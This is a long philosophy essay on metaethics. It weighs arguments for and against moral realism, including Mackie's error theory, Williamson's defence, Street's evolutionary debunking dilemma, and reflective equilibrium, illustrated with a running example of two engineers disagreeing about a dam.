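Mackie's first argument starts from how moral codes differ between societies, periods and classes. He recognised that these differences are only a fact of anthropology and entail nothing about whether any code is correct, so he argued about which explanation of them is best. Philosophy Level's *Mackie's Argument from Relativity* quotes him as saying that people seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. We should expect moral codes to vary if they reflect ways of life, whereas if they are perceptions of objective values, most of these perceptions must be badly distorted.

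One reply is that people apply the same principles in different circumstances. A society that cannot feed everyone through the winter may let its old people die, while a richer one looks after them, and both may think that children should do what they can for their parents. Mackie answered that people often judge a particular act directly, without relying on a principle they share with others. This reply also fails to explain the engineers' disagreement, since they agree about all the circumstances. But the engineers are imaginary, and it is hard to establish how many real disputes are like theirs. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Reality and the Empirical Sciences* reports that the philosopher Thomas Pölzler looked for studies showing deep moral disagreement that didn't come from factual disagreement, bias or irrationality. He concluded that the existing studies do not establish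 that such disagreement exists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* points out that realists can also accept that deep disagreement exists and explain it differently. People have strong motives to get moral questions wrong. Those who will use the dam's electricity have a reason to think well of it, just as slave owners had a reason to think well of slavery. Maxwell (1999), in *Are there Objective Values?*, goes further and argues that if value is objective, existing whether or not we notice it, we should expect to be mistaken about it often, as we are about the physical world.

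This seems right, but it explains why people make mistakes better than why their mistakes match their ways of life. A realist has to attribute that pattern to bias and then explain why her own way of life hasn't biased her. The argument from relativity therefore counts somewhat against realism, mainly by making moral knowledge harder to defend. It doesn't support the stronger error theory over subjectivism, because subjectivists also expect moral codes to vary.

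### The argument from queerness

Mackie's second argument is that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". His model was Plato's Form of the Good. Plato thought that philosopher-kings could have unchecked power because knowing the Good would make them pursue it, whatever else they wanted. An ordinary fact, such as a flood forecast, gives someone a reason to move her furniture only if she wants it to stay dry. Mackie also objected that we would need a special faculty to know about such values.

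Strangeness alone is a poor objection to objective values, since black holes are strange too, and they exist. *The Argument from Queerness* describes Mackie's case against such values as a set of smaller arguments, each meant to show that some supposed feature of them does not fit a scientific picture of the world. If we can explain everything we observe, including people's moral judgements, without objective values, we have no reason to believe in them.

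The argument is weakest if the strange feature of moral facts is their power to motivate, because a realist can cite the refugee worker with depression to deny that they move everyone who knows them. It is harder to deny that moral facts give people *reasons*, and the philosopher Jonas Olson bases his version of the argument on these reasons in *Moral Error Theory* (2014). The rules of etiquette apply to us only relative to a convention. Moral facts would count in favour of an act whatever anyone's ends or conventions were, which Olson finds metaphysically mysterious. Some realists answer that the norms of good evidence also give us reasons of this kind, so an error theorist would have to give up those norms too.

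Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, challenges Olson to say what the mystery is. He uses a standard theory of properties and relations, on which two expressions pick out the same relation if they apply to the same things in every possible world. Suppose that torturing people for fun is wrong in every possible world. Then "tortures for fun" and "wrongly tortures for fun" pick out the same relation, although only the second contains a moral word. Nobody finds that relation metaphysically mysterious when the first phrase is used for it, so it can't be metaphysically mysterious when the second is used. Williamson concludes that the supposed mystery comes from confusing relations with the words for them.

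An error theorist will say that torture is not wrong in any possible world. If that is correct, "wrongly tortures for fun" applies to nobody, and the two phrases pick out different relations. So Williamson shows that a realist who accepts his theory of properties needn't accept Olson's premises, but he does not show that the realist is right about torture.

Williamson also argues that Olson's theory contradicts itself. If there are no moral facts, it isn't true that torturing for fun is always impermissible. By ordinary logic, it follows that torturing for fun is sometimes permissible. But this is also a moral claim, so Olson has to reject it. An error theorist could avoid the contradiction by rejecting only claims that an act is required or forbidden, and taking "permissible" to mean only "not forbidden". Olson can't easily do this, because he counts permissibility as irreducibly normative.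 The more limited theory looks consistent, but it implies that torture is permissible, and most people would find it hard not to hear that as a terrible moral view.

### What ordinary people think they are claiming

The first part of error theory is partly a claim about ordinary speakers, which psychologists have tried to test. In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. The students rated how much they agreed with each statement and marked it as true, false or an opinion. For each student, the experimenters then picked five statements, two of them ethical, on which the student had a fairly strong view, and said that somebody else disagreed. Students could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither of them was mistaken, or that they might be mistaken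 themselves.

A student scored 3 if they treated a statement as true or false and thought someone had made a mistake, 1 if they called it an opinion and thought nobody had to be mistaken, and 2 if their answers were mixed. A second experiment, with 76 participants, replaced the question about truth and opinion with one about whether there could be a correct answer.

| Kind of statement | First experiment, average score | Second experiment, average score |
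|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

In the second experiment, the difference between ethics and fact was too small to be statistically significant, and 70 per cent of the answers about ethics got the highest score. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) also found that people consider ethical statements almost as objective as statements of physical fact, though younger people do so less.

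But the answers varied with the subject. In Goodwin and Darley's first experiment, 61 per cent of the students called it true that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad. Only 2 per cent called a statement defending abortion true, although the students agreed with it on average. Only 13 of the 50 students gave all the ethical statements the same status. Beebe reports that the same psychologists later found that people treat a moral claim as more objective when they think others agree with it. So some students may have used "true" to mean something closer to "uncontroversial".

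Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, got almost the opposite result. They recruited 172 Americans through an online labour market and a college, taught them the difference between making a moral judgement and a claim about morality, and tested their understanding. After excluding people who answered carelessly or failed the checks, they analysed the remaining 117. Some tasks were abstract, such as choosing whether moral facts are more like discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions or illusions. Others were concrete and described a dispute about a particular case, such as whether men who violently punish their children are cruel. On average, 77 per cent of answers to the abstract tasks and 89 per cent of answers to the concrete ones were anti-realist. Half the participants were consistently anti-realist, and none was consistently realist.

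Much of the difference comes from how the researchers classified the answers. Suppose two people from the same culture disagree about whether an act is wrong, and a participant says one of them must be mistaken. Earlier researchers counted this answer as realist, but someone who thinks the majority view in a culture decides what is wrong there would give it too. Pölzler and Wright therefore also asked such participants about two people from different cultures. When they reclassified their own data in the older way, realist answers rose from 13 to 35 per cent in the abstract task and from 11 to 40 per cent in the concrete ones. Calling a moral claim "true" isn't a sign of realism either, since subjectivists also think some moral claims are true.

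Even 40 per cent is well below 70, so the classification can't explain everything. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge that they used no extreme cases such as murder, and that most of their tasks offered four anti-realist options and only two realist ones. Some individual results are also hard to believe. Only 2 per cent of answers were realist about refusing to hire someone because of their race, and none was realist about cheating on one's wife out of boredom.

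Participants may not have understood what the researchers were asking. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most people do not interpret these questions as researchers intend, so the usual methods don't reliably measure what people think about morality's status. People may also choose answers that make a good impression. In one study in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2024), participants changed their answers when asked to respond as they thought would please someone who agreed or disagreed with them, but telling them that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. Better informed participants do not seem to be more objectivist. *Moral progress, knowledge and error* reports that most people, including most philosophers and philosophy students, do not believe in objective moral progress, knowledge or error. This fits poorly with the PhilPapers survey, in which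 most philosophers favoured moral realism.

Error theorists can reply that people may presuppose objectivity when they argue about a dam, even if they deny it in a questionnaire. The American philosopher David Brink similarly defends realism by appealing to what moral practice presupposes, not to what a Gallup poll would find. But this claim about what people presuppose needs its own evidence. If many competent speakers can say that cruelty is wrong and also that its wrongness depends on their culture, then objectivity seems less essential to wrongness than magic is to being a witch. It seems more like the old belief that whales are fish, which people could give up and still talk about whales. This would weaken both the case for the stronger error theory and a common argument for realism, which holds that morality seems objective to nearly everyone and that we should trust this appearance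 until somebody refutes it.

### Truths that depend on attitudes

If moral words do not require objectivity, our attitudes could make moral judgements true. Under the simplest form of subjectivism, which Boston Review describes, the engineer's disapproval makes "the dam should not be built" true when he says it, even if he disapproves only because he misread a survey.

More careful subjectivists appeal to idealised attitudes. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is wrong if an ideal observer would disapprove of it. This observer would know all the non-moral facts, imagine them vividly, have no favourites and be consistent, but would otherwise be a normal person. On Firth's view, "the dam should not be built" is true if such an observer would disapprove of building it. The observer would give the families' losses their full weight, even if neither engineer had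 ever thought about them.

The theory gives a clear answer only if all ideal observers would react in the same way. Two of them might imagine the valley equally vividly and still differ over how much the fish matter, and Firth's description doesn't rule this out. It is also unclear why these particular idealisations should matter. We trust a witness who had a good view because a good view helps people see what happened. If impartial observers are similarly better at noticing what is wrong, something other than their reactions makes it wrong. A subjectivist can say instead that we happen to care about impartial reactions, but someone who doesn't care about them can reasonably ask why they should decide the matter for her.

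Constructivists try to derive moral truths from what it is to value anything. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, they need reasons, which they get from how they think of themselves, for example as an engineer or a mother. But they can also ask why those roles should matter. Korsgaard thinks these questions end with a person's humanity, meaning her capacity to reflect and choose. Anyone who values anything must value that capacity in herself and, because reasons are essentially public, in other people too. "The dam should not be built" would then be true if building it were inconsistent with valuing the families' humanity. The other engineer would be wrong by her own commitments, whatever she felt about the valley.

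Many critics accept that a person has to value her own capacity to choose but deny that this commits her to valuing anyone else's. Sharon Street, another American constructivist, thinks that simply being someone who values things doesn't commit a person to any particular values. On her view, what a person ought to do follows from that person's own values together with the non-moral facts. "The dam should not be built" is true for the engineer who opposes it if his judgement withstands scrutiny in light of his other values. It may be false for his colleague, even if neither of them has made a mistake. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued torturing people above everything else, would have reason to torture them. She suggests that nobody like that has ever existed, and that our reactions to someone so strange may be unreliable.

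The engineer could then correct his values by reasoning even if there were no objective truth for them to match, as other forms of subjectivism also allow. Perhaps he could correct every judgement except those that fit everything else he values.

### Natural facts and the open question

Naturalist realists think that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, which we could investigate in much the same way as facts about health. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the American philosopher Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew all about his body and circumstances would want him to drink clear fluids. Railton says that drinking them is good for Lonnie, and that facts about his body make it so. Railton then takes moral rightness to be roughly what would be rational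 from a social point of view that counts everybody's interests equally. On this account, "the dam should not be built" is true if building it would serve those interests less well than not building it.

In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Richard Boyd compares goodness to health. Many different things make a person healthy, and they tend to support one another. Boyd thinks the things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, form a similar cluster. "The dam should not be built" would be true if the dam would do more to damage this cluster than to support it. As with Railton's view, the fish seem to matter only if people need them or the theory is extended to animals.

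The English philosopher G. E. Moore had tried to rule out all theories of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose someone says that "good" means "satisfies human needs". We can agree that the dam satisfies human needs and still ask whether it is good. This is an open question, meaning that a person who understands the words can still wonder about the answer, whereas nobody who understands the words can wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought that the question would remain open whatever natural property we chose, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

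The usual reply is that people who understood the word "water" could once wonder whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Moore's test may show that two expressions differ in meaning, but not that they pick out different properties. Williamson makes the same point with "furze" and "gorse", two names for one plant. Someone can learn the two words at different times of year without realising that furze is gorse.

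The English philosopher Derek Parfit rejected the comparison with water or heat. "Heat" means something like "whatever property has these effects", so scientists could discover which property that was. Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the meanings of moral words don't leave room for a similar discovery. A naturalist like Boyd can answer that they do, and that "good" refers to whatever property has mostly guided our use of the word.

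### Moral Twin Earth

In 1991, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested that answer with a thought experiment based on one by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. When people there say "water", they mean XYZ. If a visitor from Earth said "water is H₂O" and a local replied "no, it is XYZ", both would be right, because they would be talking about different liquids.

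On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" to guide their actions and to praise and blame one another, just as we do. Suppose that the property governing how people use these words on Earth has to do with the consequences of acts, while on Moral Twin Earth it has to do with following certain rules, perhaps because people there feel guilt more easily and sympathy less. If moral words worked like "water", the two groups would mean different properties by "right" and could not disagree about what is right. Horgan and Timmons thought the two groups plainly could disagree. If so, naturalists can't explain what "right" refers to in the way they explain what "water" refers to.

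Williamson is willing to accept that such groups would be talking past each other, at least about some kinds of value. Street uses a similar case to argue that a view of this kind isn't really realist, because neither group would be making a mistake. Williamson points out that people on Twin Earth aren't making a mistake either when they use "water" for something else, and "Water is H₂O" is still an objective truth.

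This shows that facts about what is right in our sense could be objective, but it doesn't help much if the two groups share a river. They could agree that building a dam would be right in Earth's sense and wrong in the other group's, and still have to decide whether to build it. With water, they have nothing left to decide once they have sorted out what each group means by the word. A realist could say instead that all words people use to settle what to do refer to the same property. That would make the disagreement genuine, but the realist would have to explain how a word's role in guiding action picks out one property when different properties have guided its use.

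### Non-natural facts and supervenience

For a non-naturalist, "the dam should not be built" is true because there is a decisive reason not to build it. The existence of that reason is a separate fact from the loss of the homes and the fish. Moore thought goodness is a simple property that we cannot define. Parfit compared truths about reasons to truths of mathematics, and denied that they require any strange objects to exist.

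The philosopher David Enoch gives two arguments for such facts in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). The first is that we can't seriously deliberate about what to do without assuming that there are facts about what we have reason to do. He thinks this justifies believing in them, much as we may be justified in believing in numbers because science needs them. Critics reply that needing to assume something doesn't make it true. Enoch's second argument is that if moral judgements merely reported preferences, we should treat moral disagreements as we treat differences in preference. If one friend wants to play tennis and another wants to see a film, they should give their wishes equal weight, and perhaps toss a coin. But the engineer would not think he ought to toss a coin about destroying people's homes. This argument is strong against simple subjectivism but weaker against views that already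 distinguish what people want from what they would want after reflection.

Non-naturalists have particular trouble explaining supervenience, the principle that there can be no moral difference without a descriptive one. If another possible world matches ours in every descriptive detail, building the dam can't be wrong here and right there. Nearly everyone accepts this principle. Hare had his own explanation of it, and naturalists can explain it too, because if wrongness is itself a natural property, two worlds with all the same natural properties can't differ in what is wrong.

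But if wrongness is a separate property, it is puzzling that it can never vary while everything else stays the same. Hume held that there are no necessary connections between distinct things, so we can ask why there couldn't be a world with exactly the same lost homes and dead fish in which nothing wrong happened. Many non-naturalists answer that basic moral principles hold in every possible world, and that these principles together with the descriptive facts determine which acts are wrong. This explains why particular acts can't differ only morally, but not why the principles hold in every possible world. Some non-naturalists say this needs no explanation, just as the basic truths of mathematics perhaps need none. Others deny that the principles do hold in every possible world.

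On Williamson's theory of properties, properties that necessarily go together are a single property, so two distinct properties can't be necessarily connected in this way. He doesn't regard this as a victory for naturalism, because a property that we can describe in both moral and non-moral words is no more non-moral than moral. The theory also implies that if torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, the fact that it is wrong is the same fact as 7 being prime, because both hold in every possible world. Williamson calls this "strange, but true". Many philosophers would take it as a reason to distinguish facts more finely, but then the puzzle about supervenience returns.

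### How far Williamson's defence goes

Williamson thinks realism should start with an advantage. Linguists use the same framework for "ought" and "must" whether the subject is duty or probability, and "four good nurses helped" easily combines an evaluative word with a number and a job. So in his view, we should assume that theories which work for other language also work for moral language until somebody shows otherwise. On the usual theories, every meaningful predicate picks out a property, and if a sentence is not true, its negation is.

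That makes it very likely that *some* sentence containing a moral word is true, but it doesn't show which. "Haunted" also picks out a property on these theories, and the true sentences containing it are ones like "This house is not haunted." Someone who thinks no act is ever wrong can accept everything Williamson says about logic and meaning.

Williamson's example of a leopard chasing an impala is a better case of an objective truth about value. Catching the impala would be good for the leopard and bad for the impala. Neither animal is mistaken, and what nourishes or kills them doesn't depend on anyone's attitude. Similarly, the dam would be bad for the fish even if nobody cared about fish. If this is a value judgement, at least one value judgement is objectively true, and step 3 is false as it stands. A defender of the four-step argument could reply that "bad for the fish" only describes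 what would happen to them. Both engineers accept that description but still disagree about whether the government should build the dam.

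## Whether evidence and reasoning could reach moral truths

Suppose step 3 is wrong and "the government should not build the dam" is objectively true. The engineers might still have no way to find out. Evidence could correct their beliefs about the leak because a leak makes alarms more likely, but it isn't obvious that wrongness makes anything more likely.

### The proton and the burning cat

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman set out this difficulty in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of a 1977 book. He first showed how closely moral thinking can resemble science. His example was the principle that we should always choose to have five people alive and one dead rather than the reverse. If a doctor in an emergency room can save either one badly injured patient or five others, it seems right to save the five, which supports the principle. But if five patients each need a different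 organ, and a healthy man in for routine tests is a suitable donor for all of them, the principle implies that the doctor should kill him for his organs. Hardly anyone accepts that, so the case counts against the principle.

Physicists use thought experiments too, but they can also test their hypotheses against the world. Harman asked whether we can do the same in ethics. If you come round a corner and see children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, you can see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Your moral upbringing affects what you see, but Harman didn't think this made ethics special, because all observation depends on background theory. A physicist needs a lot of theory to look at a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and think "There goes a proton".

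Harman thinks the two thoughts differ in what explains them. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which caused the trail. If her training alone explained her thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence that a proton was there. To explain your thought about the cat, we need to mention the children, the petrol and your moral sensibility, but apparently not the wrongness of what the children did. Even if they burned the cat *because* it was wrong, the explanation of their behaviour is their belief that it was wrong.

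To conclude that we have no evidence for moral claims, we would also have to assume that evidence supports only what helps to explain it. Harman admitted that this assumption is too strong. We can have evidence for claims about the average American, even though they don't explain anything we observe about a particular American. MIT OpenCourseWare's *What's your evidence?* (2005) gives another counterexample. If Smith is lying in the sun today, that is evidence that he will be sunburnt tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunburn doesn't explain why he is lying there.

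These counterexamples don't help the moral realist much. We know what to expect for Smith because we have seen other people burn after lying in the sun, and we calculate averages from facts about individuals. Nobody has observed cruelty and wrongness separately and found that they go together. A realist who thinks wrongness is itself some natural property can explain how we observe it, but first has to explain how we know which property it is.

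### Whether Hitler's depravity explains anything

Nicholas Sturgeon, an American naturalist, replied that we explain things by moral facts all the time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out his test. If an assumption is irrelevant to explaining a fact, that fact would have been true even if the assumption had been false. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would have had a different character and would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews, so his depravity is relevant to explaining what he did. If slavery had been less bad, it would have caused less suffering, and the American anti-slavery movement would probably have grown more slowly. And if the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would not have been burning a cat, and you would not have thought they were doing something wrong.

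Harman might object that this changes too much. We could instead imagine that every non-moral fact stays the same and only the wrongness disappears. You would then have the same thought about the cat. Sturgeon accepted this, but pointed out that physics fails the same test. If the physicist's theory were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still think "There goes a proton" when she saw one.

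Both tests treat the physicist and the moral observer alike, but the first test is too easy to pass. In an example from *What's your evidence?*, Donald rudely shouts "Boo!" in a crowded room, and a tape recorder picks up the sound. If Donald had not been rude, he would not have shouted, and there would be no "Boo!" on the tape. So his rudeness passes the test, although the recorder was responding only to the noise.

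Injustice may help explain why people rebel, much as redness helps explain why a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson dot. The dot's being crimson is enough to explain the peck, but its redness is also relevant, because the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet dot too. People likewise rebel against low wages, floggings and rigged courts, and "injustice" may capture what these have in common better than any list of particular grievances. But this doesn't require moral realism. Sinclair argues that expressivists can accept such explanations too, so the explanations can't settle the dispute between expressivism and its rivals.

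The engineers' disagreement shows another limit of Sturgeon's test. The engineer who opposes the dam can say that if building it had not been wrong, perhaps because the valley was empty, he would not have opposed it. His colleague can say that if building it had been wrong, perhaps because the wall was likely to burst over a city, she would not have favoured it. Each judgement passes the test if we assume that it is true, so we can't use the test to decide which of them is right. Two physicists with rival theories could also each explain their own observations, but they could look for an experiment for which the theories predict different results. The engineers can't do this, because they already agree about everything that either of them could predict.

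### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) asks what explains the general pattern of human values, whereas Harman asked what explains a single moral judgement. Almost everywhere, people think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return help. Creatures that thought the opposite would have endangered themselves and attacked their offspring, so they would have left few descendants.

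Street thinks that natural selection shaped simple tendencies, like the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, and that these tendencies then influenced what people came to believe. She doesn't claim that people inherit whole moral judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt that the situation called for killing another male's young, and our considered moral views would probably have been different too. Street admits that the details of this history are speculative, and presents her argument as showing what follows if the history is roughly correct.

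A realist then has to say how selection is related to the moral truths, and Street thinks that both possible answers are bad.

If there is no relation, selection has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Since there are vastly more possible sets of values than true ones, most of our value judgements would then probably be false.

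Street argues that if natural selection and moral truths are related, it must be because selection favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths. She calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis. On the rival adaptive link account, value judgements helped our ancestors by connecting situations with useful responses, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

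| What we observe | Tracking account | Adaptive link account |
|---|---|---|
| People think they should care for their own children | It is true, and seeing this helped them reproduce | Parents who thought so cared for their children, and more of the children survived |
| People tend to favour their own group over outsiders | It has no good explanation if this tendency is a moral mistake | Favouring the group directed help to relatives and to people likely to return it |
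| Nobody thinks that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it | It is false | Screaming at purple things would have been useless or harmful |

The adaptive link account is simpler because it doesn't need to mention moral truths. It also makes clear where the advantage comes from. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but Street points out that nobody can trip over an irreducibly moral truth or be eaten by one. Similarly, most animals never evolved the ability to detect the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves, because it would have used energy without benefiting them.

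Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to tracking fail and that realists can accept it. The idea is more plausible for naturalists, because if goodness has to do with meeting needs, recognising what meets them could have helped our ancestors. Street replies that a realist must still explain how creatures with our history came to identify goodness with the right natural facts.

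Street takes the dilemma to support her constructivism, not the conclusion that we know nothing about value. On this account, when evolution shaped our attitudes, there was no independent truth about value for it to lead us away from. Her view supports the four-step argument only in part, because it still allows reasoning to correct values.

### Whether a third factor could connect values with the truth

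Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists have to explain why our moral beliefs match the moral truths as well as they do. He denies that one must cause the other, since two things can match because of a third, as when two clocks agree because the same person set them both. Enoch suggests that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good, usually because it makes other good things possible. Selection favours whatever promotes survival, so on his account it has given us values that promote something good, and many of them are roughly correct even though no moral truth ever affected anyone.

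Enoch also thinks a modest explanation is enough, because people make plenty of moral mistakes and the match between moral beliefs and moral truths is therefore fairly loose. He admits that some luck remains, because natural selection happened to favor something good. But one lucky match is easier to accept than a separate one for each of our values.

Enoch assumes a value judgement, that survival is good, to defend value judgements. That circularity is not a decisive objection on its own, because we also rely on our eyes when we study how eyes evolved, and nobody has found a way to check all of our faculties without relying on any of them.

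A more serious worry is that almost any creature could give the same explanation. Street imagines people who evolved like social insects and see their own survival as good only when it is useful to the community. Their philosophers could say that the community's flourishing is what is really good, that selection favoured devotion to it, and that their values are therefore mostly right. By contrast, the study of eyesight could have shown that our vision is unreliable, and in the case of optical illusions it does. Because the evolutionary explanation would reassure almost any species about its own values, it gives us little reason to trust ours.

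### Whether reasoning could correct what evolution gave us

People evolved a general ability to think and used it to reach conclusions, such as quantum mechanics, that had never helped anyone survive. Perhaps they can do the same in ethics. Parfit, whom Street quotes, suggested that just as cheetahs were selected for speed, we may have been selected for "our ability to respond to reasons". In Street's comparison, someone who can reason is like a sailor with a compass, who doesn't have to go wherever the wind takes the boat. FitzPatrick (2008) argues that debunkers assume too much about evolution's influence on our moral beliefs and underestimate what independent reflection can do.

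Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed people's values, but denies that it gives them an independent guide to moral truth. We can assess a value judgement only by using other value judgements, together with the facts. If all our value judgements were distorted to begin with, we are sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools". *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* (McKay 2023) defends a similar view, that moral reflection depends on a grasp of moral properties, and that this grasp evolved before we began to reflect.

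Whether reflection succeeds depends on what kinds of errors we start with. If we weigh a stone on twenty scales, each a little inaccurate in its own way, the average will be close to the true weight, but averaging won't help if every scale reads two kilograms too heavy. People have used their concern for fairness to criticise their preference for their own group, and this could be a case of sound judgements correcting an unsound one. But calling it a correction assumes that the judgements about fairness were the sound ones. FitzPatrick's reply therefore shows that reasoning could reach moral truths if enough of our starting points were close to them, but not that they were.

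### The comparison with mathematics

Nobody has observed the number 12 or been affected by it, yet hardly anyone doubts that 5 + 7 = 12. Realists often conclude from this that moral knowledge is no more problematic than mathematical knowledge. Williamson goes further and extends his presumption about moral language to moral knowledge in general.

Harman rejected the comparison between morality and mathematics. He argued that scientists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly, whereas they never seem to need purely moral assumptions. This difference is real, but it doesn't extend to all of mathematics, because physicists have no use for higher set theory.

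Evolution might seem to mark another difference. If one lion goes behind a bush and then a second lion joins it, anyone who thinks that one and one make zero is in danger. So it looks as though selection favoured the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 because it is true. The American philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane, who has written extensively on the comparison, argues that this is a mistake. What endangers our ancestor is the following fact:

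> There is a lion *x* behind the bush and a lion *y* behind the bush, and *x* is not *y*.

This sentence doesn't mention numbers. If numbers did not exist, as some philosophers believe, the lions would be just as dangerous. We can therefore explain why our ancestors counted as they did without assuming mathematical objects exist, just as Street explains why they cared for their children without assuming moral facts exist. If her argument refutes moral realism, a similar one threatens realism about mathematics.

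Proof doesn't separate the two subjects either. Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, but they have to accept some of those axioms without proof, partly because of what follows from them. Under the axiom of choice, we can pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for choosing. The axiom implies that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that can be reassembled into two balls of the original size. Most mathematicians accepted this strange result and kept the axiom. With the patient in Room 306, most people keep their judgement about the case and give up the principle.

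Clarke-Doane thinks the comparison fails at a different point. Euclid assumed that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one parallel to it. In hyperbolic geometry there are infinitely many. Mathematicians no longer ask which of these is correct as pure mathematics, because each is true of its own kind of space. If every consistent mathematical theory likewise describes some structure, it isn't surprising that mathematicians' beliefs are reliable, because their axioms only need to be consistent to be true of something.

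We could say the same about ethics, but it wouldn't tell us what to do. Suppose two consistent moral systems, with their own words "ought₁" and "ought₂", each describe their own moral facts perfectly. The engineers might then agree that the government ought₁ not to build the dam and ought₂ to build it. They would know all the moral facts and still have to decide about the dam, like the people from Earth and Moral Twin Earth who share a river. Clarke-Doane (2026) makes this a general objection in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*. He says that even if Williamson is right that we know many objective truths about what we ought to do, such knowledge "does not settle what to do".

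A realist can reply that only one "ought" has real authority, but if there can be two kinds of "ought", there can presumably be two kinds of authority, and we could ask which to follow. A better reply is to reject pluralism about ethics from the start and insist that there is only one set of moral facts. The realist must then explain how we came to be right about that particular set, which mathematical pluralists don't have to do for mathematics.

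Scanlon, another realist, holds that different subjects, such as mathematics and ethics, have their own standards of truth. *Reason monolithism* (2023) concludes that this view doesn't need a tracking relation, so it avoids Street's dilemma as she stated it but faces another version.

### Reflective equilibrium

In practice, philosophers who want to find out what is right mostly do what Harman did with the two hospital cases. Goodman had described a similar procedure for logic. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't change. The American philosopher John Rawls applied this to ethics and called the result "reflective equilibrium":

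1. Collect the judgements you are most confident of, leaving out those you made in anger or because you had something to gain.
2. Look for principles that would explain them.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, give up whichever seems less credible.
4. Consider rival moral theories and any relevant facts, and repeat until nothing conflicts.

After considering Room 306, for example, we might replace "save the greater number" with "save the greater number, but don't kill anyone as a means of doing so". We could then test this on a runaway tram that will hit five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Many people think diverting the tram is permissible, and the new principle allows it because the death of the one person is not what saves the five.

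The judgements themselves can also improve. Maxwell observes that many of Bach's contemporaries thought his music was a dry exercise. People who now hear compassion and joy in it don't know more neutral facts about the notes. Maxwell thinks they have discovered something, and that we learn about the value of people and institutions in a similar way. A sceptic will say they have only acquired a taste. Maxwell answers that this belittles what seems to be genuine learning, but he doesn't offer a test to distinguish learning from acquiring a taste.

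### What reflection converges on

When people start from different judgements, reflective equilibrium can drive them further apart. Suppose two people each think it more likely than not that the principle "save the greater number" is true, and think the same of the judgement "it would be wrong to cut up the patient in Room 306". They treat the two claims as independent. Then they notice that the claims can't both be true, and conditionalise on this.

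| | Her credence before | Her credence after | His credence before | His credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| It would be wrong to cut up the patient | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Her initial credence that both were true was 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), and the contradiction rules that out. That leaves 0.46, of which 0.36 is her credence that the principle is true and the judgement false, so her credence in the principle becomes 0.36 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.78. Both of them began by thinking that the principle was probably true and that cutting up the patient was probably wrong. They noticed the same contradiction and neither made a mistake, but she now thinks the operation is probably acceptable and he thinks the principle is probably false.

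Shared evidence about facts can also push people apart for a while, as it did with the election experts, but they could wait for the election to settle the question. The theorem about merging opinions assumes that both people see the same evidence and that it eventually settles every question. In reflective equilibrium, each person's own judgements about cases mostly serve as the evidence. If we describe another hospital to these two people, they may form two more judgements that differ.

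They could treat other people's judgements as shared evidence, as the engineer with the correlated prior did when she learned what people who had lived in the valley thought about extinction. But her colleague may think that anyone who spends a year by a river grows fond of it, whatever the truth about extinction, and so learn nothing from the residents. The engineers could settle a disagreement about the sensor's reliability by draining the reservoir and looking for leaks, but to find out how reliable the residents are about value, they would already need to know whether extinction is worse.

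Many people therefore point to convergence as the main difference between science and ethics. As Viggiano sets out the argument, beliefs about natural facts tend to converge in the long run, while moral beliefs show no such tendency even after centuries of debate. The claim about moral beliefs is too strong, since almost nobody now defends slavery, which respectable people once defended with elaborate arguments. Michael Smith thought that agreement of this kind gave us some reason to expect fully rational people to converge. But it is good evidence of moral truth only if people reached it in a way that tends to lead to the truth, and not because they came to share institutions and interests. Harman and Street raised doubts about whether people form their moral beliefs in such a way.

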